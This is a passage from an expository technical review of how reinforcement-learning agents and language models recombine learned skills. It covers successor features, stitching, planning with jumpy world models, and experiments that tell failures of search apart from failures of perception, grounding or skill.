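An agent can also do without a graph if it has a library of policies and remembers what each tends to achieve. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) describes the reward of any task as *φ* · *w*. The features *φ* record events such as picking up a certain kind of object, and the weights *w* give the value of each event in the current task. For every policy *π*ᵢ in its library, the agent learns successor features, *ψ*ᵢ(*s*, *a*). These are the expected totals of each feature if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows *π*ᵢ, with later events counting for less. The value of a policy in a new task is then *ψ*ᵢ · *w*, which the agent can calculate without new experience.

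The agent chooses its actions by generalised policy improvement:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i \; \psi_i(s,a) \cdot w$$

The agent predicts the value of taking each possible action and then following each known policy, and it takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if these predictions are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every known policy. It can be better than all of them because the agent chooses again at every step and can switch between policies.

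In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms to a goal, picking up objects whose values changed from task to task. Over 250 tasks, its average reward was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies. In another, Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach four targets, and its performance on eight others also improved. In both experiments, only the rewards changed between tasks, while actions kept the same effects.

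A small example shows what this method can't do. A chest gives a reward of 10, but only to an agent holding a key. The key is three steps away, the chest is four steps beyond it, and every step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. The agent has learned two policies: "go to key", which stops at the key, and "go to chest".

Suppose the key itself gives no reward. At the start, "go to key" has a value of 0 because it never opens the chest, and "go to chest" has a value of 0 because the agent would arrive without the key. The method therefore has no basis for choosing between them, although fetching the key and then going to the chest has a value of 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.3. The guarantee still holds, but it now ensures only a value of at least 0.

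Now suppose the key gives a reward of 1. "Go to key" is worth 1 × 0.9² = 0.81, so the agent fetches the key. Once it has the key, "go to chest" is worth 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3, and the agent switches policies. An observer would see it fetch a key and then open a chest, though it might never have practised them in that order.

The reward for the key lets the agent succeed without looking ahead, but it can also mislead the agent. For example, a second key, one step away, might also give a reward of 1 but not fit the chest, and the agent might never be able to put a key down. The nearer key would then be worth 1 and the right one 0.81, so the agent would take the wrong key and be unable to open the chest.

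Barreto and colleagues say their method corresponds "in some sense" to planning at a higher level. It compares the predicted results of several courses of action, which is a very shallow internal search. But after the first action, each of these follows a single policy forever, so the method never evaluates a sequence such as "go to key, then go to chest".

People may reuse old solutions in a similar way. In *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a game about collecting gems. On each trial, they saw the prices of three kinds of gem and chose one of four cities, each with a different stock. During training, the best choice was always one of the same two cities. New prices then made the other two cities best. Players still chose a city that had been best in training on 68.81% of these trials, where chance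 was 50%. When they did, they picked the better of the two 92.86% of the time. Policy improvement over two stored solutions predicts this behaviour, whereas a planner that knew the stock of every city would have switched to the other two.

However, the players lost little by staying with the familiar cities. Averaged over the four new sets of prices, the better of the two trained cities was worth 165 and the best city was worth 180. The players had also visited each of the other cities on only about 6.5% of training trials, so they may not have remembered the stocks there. A planner that didn't remember those stocks would have stayed with the familiar cities too. And since each trial involved only one choice, the game didn't test whether people can work out a sequence of choices.

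### Which changes stored predictions can handle

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) examines whether people compute the value of a choice from scratch or rely partly on stored predictions about the sequence of events that follows it.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task of this kind. People first learn two sequences of pictures, 1 → 3 → 5, which ends in a large reward, and 2 → 4 → 6, which ends in a small one. They then relearn only the later part, starting from picture 3 or 4. In one condition, the experimenters swap the rewards, so that 5 leads to the small reward and 6 to the large one. In the other, they swap the connections, so that 3 leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5, while 5 and 6 keep their rewards. Finally, people choose between 1 and 2, which they haven't seen since the first phase. In both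 conditions, the better choice has changed from 1 to 2, and people can know this only by combining what they learned in the two phases.

The mathematics explains why the two changes differ. In the notation of *Reward Bases*, a paper on how animals might learn about several kinds of reward, let *r* list the reward in each situation and let *T* contain the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the current policy. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less. The values of all situations are then

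$$V = r + \gamma T r + \gamma^2 T^2 r + \dots = M r, \qquad M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots$$

The matrix *M* is called the successor representation, and successor features extend the same idea. An agent that has stored *M* can multiply it by new rewards and get correct values at once. But *M* encodes the old connections. If picture 3 now leads to picture 6, the stored entry for picture 1 still predicts picture 5 until the agent passes through picture 1 again or otherwise updates the entry.

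| What the agent relies on | Choice after swapped rewards | Choice after swapped connections |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values of 1 and 2 | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |
| Stored predictions, *M* | 2 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| Search through an up-to-date world model | 2 (right) | 2 (right) |

Momennejad and colleagues found that people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed connections, as they would if they relied on stored predictions. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* adds that people have difficulty when the policy should change. The stored predictions, *M*, describe what happens if the agent keeps making its old choices, so they can be wrong even if the world hasn't changed. The chest example fails because the stored predictions for "go to key" assume that the agent will stop at the key.

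A planner could produce the same pattern if it learned rewards faster than connections. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a 2026 study with a similar task, includes simulations of such a planner. Experimenters could rule out this explanation by checking directly that people had learned the new connections as well as the new rewards.

A recombination test can't separate planning from stored predictions if it changes only which subgoals are worth reaching. A more informative test would change a connection between subgoals and let the agent learn of the change from a starting point partway through the task. Suppose an agent has learned that the left corridor leads to a lever that opens a vault, and the right corridor to a lever that opens a cellar. In separate sessions that start beside the levers, it learns that the levers have swapped functions.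 The experimenter then puts the agent at the entrance and asks it to open the vault. If the agent relies on old predictions, it will go left, and if it searches an up-to-date world model, it will go right. The test suits only agents that can learn or remember between sessions. The experimenter should also prevent the agent from replaying old experience between sessions, because replay could correct the stored predictions.

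### Joining path segments

During training, an agent can also learn whole routes that never appeared in the data. Suppose it learns from recordings of two walks, one from a house past a well to a barn, and the other from a gate past the same well to an orchard. No recording leads from the house to the orchard, so an agent that copies whole recordings would have no route to follow. But if the well is three steps from the house and the orchard is two steps from the well, the orchard is at most five steps from the house.

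Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, write this step as

$$d(s,g) \leftarrow \min_w \left[ d(s,w) + d(w,g) \right]$$

where *d*(*s*, *g*) is the estimated distance from situation *s* to goal *g*, and *w* is any waypoint. This operation, path relaxation, is also a step in Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths. Temporal-difference learning, a common way to learn values, achieves something similar by estimating the value of each situation from the value of the next one. The value of the orchard spreads back to the well, then along the other recording to the house. Researchers call this "stitching".

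The agent can also solve the chest task without any reward for the key. Opening the chest makes it valuable to be near the chest with the key in hand. This value spreads back to the moment the agent picks up the key, and from there to the start. However, the recordings have to share a situation, or contain situations so similar that the network treats them alike. If every recording of opening the chest begins with the agent standing somewhere it has never carried the key in the other recordings, the value doesn't spread back to picking up the key.

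All the joining happens during training. At test time, the agent only chooses the action that brings it closer to the goal according to its stored estimates. Success on a route that no recording contains may reflect something much like a search that finished before the test began, as with Korf's table for Rubik's Cube.

### When waypoints no longer help

Myers and colleagues propose a property that an agent would have if training had already given it the benefits of planning. They call a policy invariant to planning if it takes the same action for a distant goal *g* as for a waypoint *w* that a planner has chosen on the way there:

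$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi(a \mid s, w), \qquad w = \text{PLAN}(s, g)$$

Myers and colleagues prove that some policies that are optimal for all nearby goals are also optimal for goals at any distance, so breaking up a long task doesn't help them. Such a policy picks the action that minimises an estimated distance to the goal. The estimates must satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance through a waypoint is never shorter than the direct distance. The proof repeatedly doubles the distance over which the policy is optimal. If the policy is optimal up to distance *c*, then any goal up to 2*c* away has a waypoint within *c*. The policy acts as if it were heading for that waypoint, so it is also optimal up to 2*c*, then 4*c*, and so on.

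The proof requires the policy to be optimal for nearby goals everywhere, but real agents make mistakes, so Myers and colleagues measured *η*, the proportion of its success that a policy keeps each time the distance to the goal doubles. In a simple navigation task, a network designed to respect the triangle inequality had an *η* of about 0.8, while several others were around 0.5. After three doublings, the first network would keep about 51% of its original success and the others about 13%. The team also trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach goals up to 10 metres away and tested it at greater distances. Some methods generalised much better than others, but none generalised perfectly.

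Myers and colleagues measured invariance to planning by comparing each policy's success with and without a planner's waypoints. A small difference can mean that the policy already chooses as well as the planner would, but a policy that acts at random is also perfectly invariant, because it ignores the goal. The measure is therefore useful only for a policy that reliably reaches nearby goals. Even then, a small difference shows that the policy doesn't need an external planner, but not whether it does its own search.

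### Adding a planner to the same policies

Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, measured what search adds by testing the same policies with and without an explicit planner. A jumpy world model predicts where a policy will have taken the agent after some time, without simulating every step in between. The planner uses it as follows:

1. It samples hundreds of candidate sequences of subgoals, 256 in mazes and 1,024 in tasks with cubes.
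2. For each sequence, it chains the model's predictions to estimate how well the agent would do if it pursued those subgoals in turn.
3. It carries out the first action of the best candidate, then plans again.

Farebrother and colleagues trained five kinds of policy on existing recordings and tested them on 35 tasks. A four-legged robot crosses a maze in 15 of the tasks, and an arm moves one to four cubes in the other 20. The table gives success rates without and with the planner.

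| Policy | All 35 tasks | Largest maze | Four cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive RL | 31% → 66% | 16% → 29% | 0% → 39% |
| One-step RL | 18% → 57% | 0% → 2% | 1% → 60% |
| Imitation | 26% → 75% | 0% → 3% | 0% → 76% |
| TD3 | 24% → 61% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 57% |
| Hierarchical imitation | 65% → 84% | 42% → 79% | 24% → 67% |

The imitation policy never completed a four-cube task by itself, but it succeeded in 76% of attempts with the planner. It must therefore have had most of the skills it needed but lacked a way to choose its next goal. The planner helped hierarchical imitation least overall, and that policy also had the highest score without it. Hierarchical imitation kept 78% of its success when the planner was removed, compared with 35% for ordinary imitation.

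Search didn't always help. In the largest maze, three policies' success rates stayed close to zero, presumably because the policies or the predictions were too poor for any sequence to work. On a few tasks, the planner lowered the success rate. The contrastive policy fell from 50% to 23% on one task in the largest maze, and the TD3 policy fell from 90% to 53% on one task in the smallest.

Part of the gain comes from the planner trying different first actions, which can compensate for a policy that acts too randomly, rather than from finding good sequences. Farebrother and colleagues tested a version that chose only the subgoals and left every action to the policy. With three cubes, the contrastive policy's success dropped from 73% to 5%, so most of its gain had come from better individual actions. For ordinary imitation with four cubes, success dropped only from 76% to 72%, so nearly all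 of the gain had come from the choice of subgoals.

Farebrother and colleagues also tested a restricted planner that, after the first action, considered only one policy for the rest of the task. This is generalised policy improvement, the method that failed to account for the value of fetching the key. On the long tasks, the full planner's success rate was, in relative terms, 89% higher than the restricted planner's and 201% higher than that of a planner that used a step-by-step world model to compare sequences of individual actions. Looking further ahead therefore helped most when the agent could do it in large steps.

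Two other systems, HIQL and SHARSA, instead train a high-level policy to pick subgoals or skills. With four cubes, HIQL succeeded in 0% of attempts and SHARSA in 9%, compared with 67% for hierarchical imitation with the planner. In the smallest maze, HIQL succeeded in 96% of attempts and hierarchical imitation with the planner in 94%, so a learned high-level policy was enough there.

Farebrother and colleagues didn't design their study to test recombination. They didn't keep particular orders of subgoals out of the recordings, so some of the gain may come from better performance on sequences the policies had effectively practised. Running the same comparison on familiar and held-out combinations would separate the two effects. If the planner raised success by 10 points on familiar combinations and 40 on equally difficult new ones, the extra 30 points would measure what search adds to recombination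 specifically.

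## How can a failure of search be told from a failure of perception, representation or skill?

An experimenter can supply one thing the agent may lack and check whether it then succeeds. Farebrother and colleagues did this when they added a planner to existing policies. The same approach works for other causes of failure. If an agent keeps opening the wrong door but succeeds once someone points out the blue one, its problem was probably grounding. The table lists six such tests.

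| Test | Result and likely cause | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Supply symbolic input instead of images | Recovery: perception | The symbols may also leave out clutter and organise the scene |
| Name the target | Recovery: grounding | If only one of several suitable objects leaves the task solvable, the name gives away the result of a search |
| Test each skill from the states that the new sequence produces | Failure here, but success from the usual starting states: skill | An earlier bad choice may have made success impossible |
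| Say which subtask is active | Recovery: skill selection or memory of progress | It can hide a later subtask that matters now |
| Supply the whole order | Recovery: search | A list also lightens memory |
| Allow more computation | Recovery: search | Extra computation also helps an agent carry out a plan it already has |

A repair that doesn't help is weaker evidence than one that does. If an agent misreads the scene and also can't turn the key, it will still fail when only one fault is corrected. An experimenter who tried the two repairs separately would wrongly rule out both causes, so trying them together is also worthwhile.

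A simpler method is to check which stages the agent got right, but this can be misleading. *VLAN* (2026), a navigation benchmark, sorts attempts by whether a model named the obstacle correctly and whether its movements succeeded. Llama-3.2-11B named the obstacle correctly and still failed in 16.7% of attempts, which the benchmark classes as pure planning failures. But the model succeeded in 21% of the attempts where it named the obstacle correctly and in 26% of those where it didn't, so what it said about the obstacle apparently didn't guide its movements.

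*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes separate checks for perception, memory, planning and decisions in navigation agents. It measures planning errors by comparing the agent's planned route with an expert's, so an equally good but different route would count as an error.

### Symbolic input and named targets

In *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability*, Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models photographs of stacked blocks, taken from the front and the side. The task was to find moves that turn one arrangement into another. In the first of three set-ups, the model did the whole task. In the second, it translated the photographs into a symbolic description, and a standard planning program found the moves. In the third, it only listed the stacks it saw in each photograph, and programs did the rest.

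| Model and scenes | Model does everything | Program finds the moves | Programs combine the views and find the moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, 20 blocks | 29% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, 100 blocks | 1% | 3% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-31B, 6 blocks | 82% | 62% | 99% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ambiguous views | 1% | 0% | 97% |

With 20 blocks, Gemini described the scenes well enough for a planner to solve 93% of the problems, so poor perception probably caused few of its failures. But Gemini may have lacked some ability other than search. Any valid plan counted, so it could always have put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up. This requires listing many moves without a mistake, but not comparing plans. The second set-up also let the model deal with one arrangement at a time.

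Gemma's failures on the ambiguous views had a different cause. In these scenes, a single photograph doesn't show whether a block rests on the visible block below it or on one hidden behind it. The descriptions of the two views disagreed on 31% of the placements, and one of the two was always right. When Gemma and another open-weight model had to combine the views themselves, they chose the right one only 50% to 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models had the information but couldn't combine it into a correct picture of the scene, which is a failure of representation, the way an agent encodes what it has observed.

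The planning program didn't help Gemma with the ambiguous views, but any planner would have failed given the wrong scene, so this result doesn't show that Gemma could plan. With six blocks, the program lowered Gemma's success rate from 82% to 62%. Using the program requires producing a formal description, which is itself a skill, and a repair that requires a new skill can cause new failures.

Researchers can also make perception worse on purpose. In *PRISM* (2026), a language model acting in simulated homes normally receives a perfect list of the visible objects. On 45 tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 74.0% of attempts with the full list, 72.0% when 20% of the objects were missing and 64.0% when 40% were missing. The drop from 74.0% to 72.0% amounts to about one task, so it may be chance. The failures that remained with the full list can't be due to missed objects.

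Telling an agent where its target is can help show whether it fails at finding the target or at planning the route. In *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022) did this on ReaSCAN, the harder version of gSCAN, by adding the number of the target's cell to each command in both training and testing. Their network's accuracy, which had averaged 82.2%, rose to 99.9% on every test set. They also trained a simple classifier to find the target from the original network's internal representations. In 88.3% of the cases that the network got wrong, the classifier also picked the wrong cell. Together with the earlier check of where gSCAN agents stopped, this is strong evidence that the difficulty was in finding the target and not in planning the route.

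Some failures come from flaws in the test. ReaSCAN's training commands never require the network to distinguish "that is" from "and", but its test of nested conditions does. When Sikarwar and colleagues replaced every "and" with "that is", 93.5% of the network's answers stayed the same. The network had learned a reasonable reading of the training data that was wrong in the test. When trained on different data, it could handle nested conditions.

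Naming the target is less reliable as a test when subgoals interact. Suppose a single-use key fits two blue doors and the agent must open the one that leads to the ball. If the experimenter says "the left door", the agent no longer has to work out which door to use the key on. If it then succeeds where it had failed before, the reason could be better grounding or that it no longer had to search.

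### Skills in unfamiliar starting states

Zhang and colleagues' robot policies often failed because each subtask had to start where the last one ended. *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) addresses this problem by training each skill to end in states from which the next can start.

In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested the same robot skills individually and in sequence in a simulated home. They first started each skill from a clean snapshot of a human demonstration. The robot picked up objects in 28 of 29 trials, reached its destination in 27 of 35 and opened doors in all seven. They then had a language-model agent call the skills in sequence to do ten household chores. On average, the robot completed 19.5% of the steps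 in the reference plans.

Some of this drop is expected because errors accumulate. The skills succeeded in 90 of 104 isolated trials, or 87%. If each step in a 12-step chore had an 87% chance of success and the first failure ended the attempt, the robot would complete 44% of the steps on average. It completed about 10% of the steps in the three 12-step chores, even though the agent could retry failed steps. The scoring may exaggerate this gap because it gave no credit for valid alternatives to the reference plan. Still, unfamiliar starting states plausibly explain much of the gap.

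In one example, the robot has to walk to a can and then pick it up. The walking skill can seem complete as soon as the can is visible, even if it is still out of reach. When Rui and colleagues required the robot to be within arm's reach of its target before starting the next skill, it turned on the radio, a chore it had previously failed. Problems carrying out the movements remained the most common cause of failure overall.

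Even an irrelevant change can disrupt a skill. In *BOSS* (2025), a robot has to put a bowl in a cabinet. The task is still possible with a potato in the bowl, but the potato changes the camera image, and such changes can make a policy fail. In a recombination test, the preceding skill often causes the change. The resulting failure is one of perception or skill, even though it looks like a failure to combine subtasks.

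The best comparison is between how often a skill succeeds alone and how often it succeeds in the sequence, counting only attempts in which the earlier skills succeeded. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) uses this comparison and describes a repair. The repair is to run the first skill many times, save the states in which it succeeds, and train the second skill starting from those states.

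Experimenters should also check that the task can still be completed from the state in question, for example by having a scripted solver try to finish it from there. If the agent has used its only key on the wrong door, even a perfect skill for opening the right door will fail, and the fault lies in the earlier choice.

### Naming the active subtask

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined why robot policies fail on new combinations of familiar instructions, in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*. (They are a different team from the one that studied Alchemy.) In their main task, a simulated arm picks up one of four objects, places it in one of four containers and presses one of four buttons, giving 64 combinations. The policy learns by imitating demonstrations and receives the whole instruction.

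They start from a mathematical bound on the generalisation gap, Δ, which is the difference between the policy's average error in testing and in training. If the error always lies between 0 and *M*, then

$$|\Delta| \le M\,(D_1 + D_2 + D_3)$$

Each *D* measures how much the training and test data differ in one respect, from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for ones with nothing in common. Let *x* be one part of the instruction, such as the object, and *y* the rest, and let *p* and *q* be the probabilities in training and in testing. Then

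$$D_1 = \sum_x |q(x) - p(x)|, \qquad D_2 = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y |q(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x)|$$

*D*₃ is the same kind of comparison for the robot's situations and actions given the whole instruction, again averaged over the training data. The first term is large if the individual parts are unfamiliar, and the second if familiar parts appear in unfamiliar combinations. The third is large if the same instruction goes with different situations or actions in the test than in training. To prove the bound, one writes the probability of an example as a product of three factors, one for each term, and changes them from their test values to their training values one at a time.

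The bound is useful as a list of possible causes, but it doesn't predict the size of the gap. If the test covers all 64 combinations equally, and each object in training always comes with the same container and button, the second term is 1.875. With the best 16 training combinations, it is still 1.5. An error between 0 and *M* can't produce a gap larger than *M* anyway, so neither value narrows the range of possible gaps.

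In the experiments, the best 16 of the 64 combinations to train on include every pairing of object and container, object and button, and container and button exactly once. One way to build such a set is to number the objects, containers and buttons from 0 to 3, then give each pairing of object and container the button whose number is the remainder when the sum of their numbers is divided by 4. A policy trained on such a set succeeded in 78.2% of attempts on the other 48 combinations. A policy trained on all 64, with the same total number of demonstrations, succeeded in 78.6%. Before success levelled off, policies did better on new combinations that contained more familiar pairs.

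Even when training covers every part of a task, failure on new combinations may not be a failure of search. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on only four combinations, in which each object had its own container and button. It did well on those but succeeded in 0.4% of attempts on the others. This doesn't show that it lacked the necessary movements. From these four tasks, a policy can't tell which word determines the container, because the object's name predicts it equally well. An agent that searched perfectly but learned the meaning of the instructions from the same data would face the same ambiguity.

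Wang and colleagues then trained this policy briefly on one demonstration of each of the 64 combinations. Success on the 60 that were new to the original policy rose from 0.4% to 54.7%. A policy trained from scratch on the same small set did much worse. The original policy had therefore learned reusable skills and mainly lacked a way to choose between them under new instructions. But the extra training included the tested combinations, so the 54.7% is not evidence of zero-shot recombination. They report a similar trend after extra training on only the 16 well-chosen combinations, which leaves most of the 64 without a demonstration.

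Retraining can also hide an ability. When Wang and colleagues gave the same 64 demonstrations to a policy that already handled new combinations well, its performance fell, perhaps because it overfit the small data set.

Another repair was to show the policy only the part of the instruction for the active subtask, first the object, then the container, then the button. A program chose that part by tracking the true positions of the objects. A policy trained on few combinations then did well on new ones. The second term of the bound disappears because the rest of the instruction can't confuse the policy. This supports skill selection as the cause of the failure, although the policy also no longer had to remember its progress or recognise when each step was complete.

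This repair has a drawback if subtasks depend on each other. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the robot places two objects in different containers. The instruction names both objects but only the second container, so the robot has to choose a container for the first object and leave the named one free. If the instruction is to place the cube and then put the ball in the red container, the cube can go in any container except the red one. A policy that sees only "cube" during the first step can't know which container to avoid, however much training it has had. If it chose evenly among the four containers, it would put the cube in the red one a quarter of the time.

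A policy that saw the whole instruction made this mistake much less often when its training covered every pairing of first object and second container. With fewer pairings, it made the mistake more often, and with the fewest, it also failed more often to grasp the first object. Wang and colleagues suggest that it had learned a false connection between the two objects. An observer might have blamed the failed grasps on poor grasping skill, when the problem was the instruction.

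If naming the active subtask makes an agent perform worse, the agent was probably using information about a later subtask. It may have done so only through a simple rule, such as "put the first object anywhere but in the container named later".

A free choice can itself make imitation harder. In a simpler task with one object, success fell from about 71% to 50% when the instruction didn't name the container. The demonstrations then showed several destinations for the same instruction, and the policy had trouble learning from them.

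### Supplying the order and allowing more time

If an agent fails even with a complete and correct plan, search can't be its only problem. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested language models this way in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model receives a dictionary that pairs words with numbers. In each turn, it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. It doesn't have to decide what to do next or know anything it hasn't been given.

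When they answered without writing out their reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed fewer than half of the runs without an error by the fifteenth turn. An average accuracy of 95.5% per turn would produce this result. Accuracy also fell as the task went on, partly because the models made more mistakes when their earlier answers contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by inserting wrong answers into the record.

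These models are old, but the result still matters for interpreting tests of planning because an agent can fail at a longer combination of subgoals even when it has the correct plan. Zhang and colleagues' robot policies, for example, also failed when given each next subtask.

The same experiments show why a gain from extra computation is weak evidence of search. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps in a single turn, while R1, a version trained to reason at length, completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. The task contained nothing to search for, so the extra computation must have helped in some other way, such as by letting the models keep track of the total. Guez and colleagues count benefit from extra thinking time as one sign of planning, but this sign is reliable only if the task is easy to execute.

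Extra thinking time may help an agent choose the order of subgoals or execute them, and comparing its success with and without being told the order can separate the two effects. Suppose extra time raises success by 30 points when the agent has to choose the order. If the gain is still 28 points when the agent is told the order, nearly all the benefit is in execution, whereas a gain of only 5 points would mean that most of it is in choosing.

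Supplying the order needs a similar control, because a written list also reminds the agent of the subgoals. The experimenter can give the agent a list of the subgoals in random order and tick off each one when it is done. For example, an agent might complete 90% of tasks when any order works but 30% when one order leads to a dead end. With the ticked list, it would still complete about 30% of the second kind, but with the correct order it would complete 88%. Poor memory and weak skills can't easily explain this pattern, so the agent probably fails because it chooses the wrong order.

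Even then, the agent may be failing to compare the possible orders, or, like the XLand agent that fell into the chasm, it may not know about the danger, which here is that the key breaks after one use. To find out which, the experimenter can first let the agent use up a key in a separate, simple room. If the agent then avoids the trap in the full task, it had lacked this knowledge. If it behaves correctly in the simple room but still falls into the trap, a failure of search is more likely.

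### Viewpoint and training

Experimenters can also change how an agent sees the world or what it practises, without changing the task's structure. If this changes the agent's success on new combinations, perception or representation caused at least part of the original failure. The Alchemy agent, for instance, improved greatly when it also learned to predict which objects were present.

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, trained the same kind of network in different surroundings. The agent learned to lift ten objects and put three of them on a bed. It then had to put the other seven on the bed, a new pairing of a familiar action with familiar objects.

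| Surroundings | Success in training | Success with the other seven objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid seen from above | 99% | 40% |
| Grid with the view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| 3D room seen through the agent's eyes | 99% | 63% |

The task's instructions and logic were the same in all three. Centring the view made the training task harder but accounted for most of the improvement on new combinations. In the centred view, the agent always appears in the same place, so an object just ahead of it looks much the same wherever the agent is. Hill and colleagues also checked that the benefit didn't come simply from seeing less of the grid.

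Another comparison tested whether a network could identify objects by colour and shape, such as a red ball, when that combination was not in its training data. A network trained on still images chose correctly in 80% of cases, while an almost identical network that controlled a moving agent reached 100%. The second network had more varied training data because moving around gave it many views of each object.

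The number of training examples mattered too. Hill and colleagues taught an agent to respond to instructions such as "find something that is not a box", with two objects in the room. When they trained "not" with only six objects, the agent was right 40% of the time with objects outside that set, which is worse than chance. With 40 training objects it reached 60%, and with 100 it reached 78%. A researcher who had tried only six might have concluded that this kind of network can't learn to generalize negation.

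None of these tasks involves much choice between plans. The same network can therefore pass or fail a recombination test for reasons unrelated to search, and one failure in one environment is weak evidence about what that kind of network can do.

*BabyAI++* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends BabyAI with coloured floor tiles that affect how the agent moves. Some are sticky, some reverse its movements, and traps end the episode. The effect of each colour changes between episodes, and a short text describes the current effects. Certain pairings of colour and effect never occur in training, so to handle them properly in the test, the agent has to connect the description to the tiles it sees.

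On a level where the agent had to put one object next to another, a network that matched each sentence to places on the map succeeded in 68.3% of test episodes, compared with 52.1% for a network without the text. A control experiment on a different level, with another network, gives reason to doubt that this gain came from grounding. There, the agent succeeded in 94.1% of training episodes with the real descriptions, 93.2% with random words and 89.7% without text. On the held-out pairings, it succeeded in 85.5% of episodes with the real descriptions and 84.6% without text, a difference well within the margin of error.

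Cao and colleagues accept that random text helped their agents about as much as real text and that the agents had not achieved true grounding. They also say they didn't ensure that the tasks required grounding, since an agent may reach its goal without knowing what the tiles do. Repair tests need a control like the random text. If an agent recovers when given a symbolic description or a list of subgoals, the experimenter should check whether it also recovers when given a scrambled version.

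The amount of training can also decide the result. In *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023) taught agents to walk to an object of a given colour and shape. They trained the agents on 20 of the 25 combinations and tested them on the other five. The agents mastered the familiar combinations after about 67,000 episodes, but took about 95,000 to reach the same standard on the new ones, while still training only on the familiar ones. Testing after 70,000 episodes would therefore have shown a gap that had almost disappeared by 100,000.

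Agents that first learned colours and shapes separately needed 600 further episodes for the familiar combinations and 5,500 for the new ones. But the first stage took 168,000 episodes, so their training took longer overall. The benefit was clearer in a harder test with one colour and two shapes, such as "red sphere cylinder". On new combinations in this test, these agents earned an average reward of 5.5 out of 10. Agents that had trained for the same number of episodes only on colour-shape pairs scored −23.2, mostly because of penalties for bumping into things and running out of time.

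Lin and colleagues also changed the part of the agent that encodes the words, keeping the rest the same. With CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions, the agents reached the standard on new combinations after about 73,000 episodes. With BERT, trained only on text, they hadn't reached it after 200,000. BERT's representations of the different instructions overlapped heavily. The difference in results therefore comes from how the agent represented the words.

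A follow-up by Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025), *Human-Like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments*, added words such as "few", "those", "above" and "between". Agents that reached 80% success in training succeeded at least 76% of the time on held-out instructions. Agents that had to learn eight prepositions at once never reached 80% in training and scored 24.8% on the held-out instructions, where guessing would give 25%. Because they hadn't learned the prepositions, they couldn't be expected to recombine them. Agents that started with two or four prepositions and added the rest later met the training standard and passed the test.

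### Predicting the whole from its parts

An experimenter can measure every part instead of repairing one at a time, then calculate how well the agent should do on the whole task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), using language models that moved simulated blocks by typing commands.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block, but a measurement of a 10 cm block is typically off by about 1 cm. The average of four measurements is typically off by only half as much, so a careful model measures repeatedly. The prediction works as follows:

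1. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues record its errors.
2. They simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size. It adds a random one of them to the true height of each block and picks the two blocks that seem tallest.
3. They repeat this 10,000 times to find the average height of the simulated builder's towers.
4. They compare the model's real towers with this prediction and with towers of randomly chosen blocks.

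The resulting score, which they call goal-directedness, is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{predicted result} - \text{random result}}$$

Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's 18 cm and the model's 17.1 cm. The score is then (17.1 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.7. A model that measures badly can still score 1, because the simulated builder's average already accounts for the model's measurement errors. The score is meant to capture how fully the model uses the abilities it has.

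In another task, the model divides up to five blocks between two towers of nearly equal height. Separate subtasks measure how well it can generate possible arrangements, evaluate them by calculating the tower heights, and select the best one. These are the three components of internal search. The best models were nearly perfect at evaluating and selecting. The search is small, since five blocks can form two towers in only 15 ways.

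The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and Everitt and colleagues left out those trained to reason at length. Most didn't fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and continued without doing so. The full task's longer text didn't explain the drop.

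A model could do poorly on the whole task without getting a low score, because the score compared its result with what its performance on the subtasks predicted. When the models had to plan and build two towers, with occasional random disturbances, none did so perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did nearly as well as predicted. GPT-4o was excellent when it only had to build, but no better than the others on the whole task, so its score was lower.

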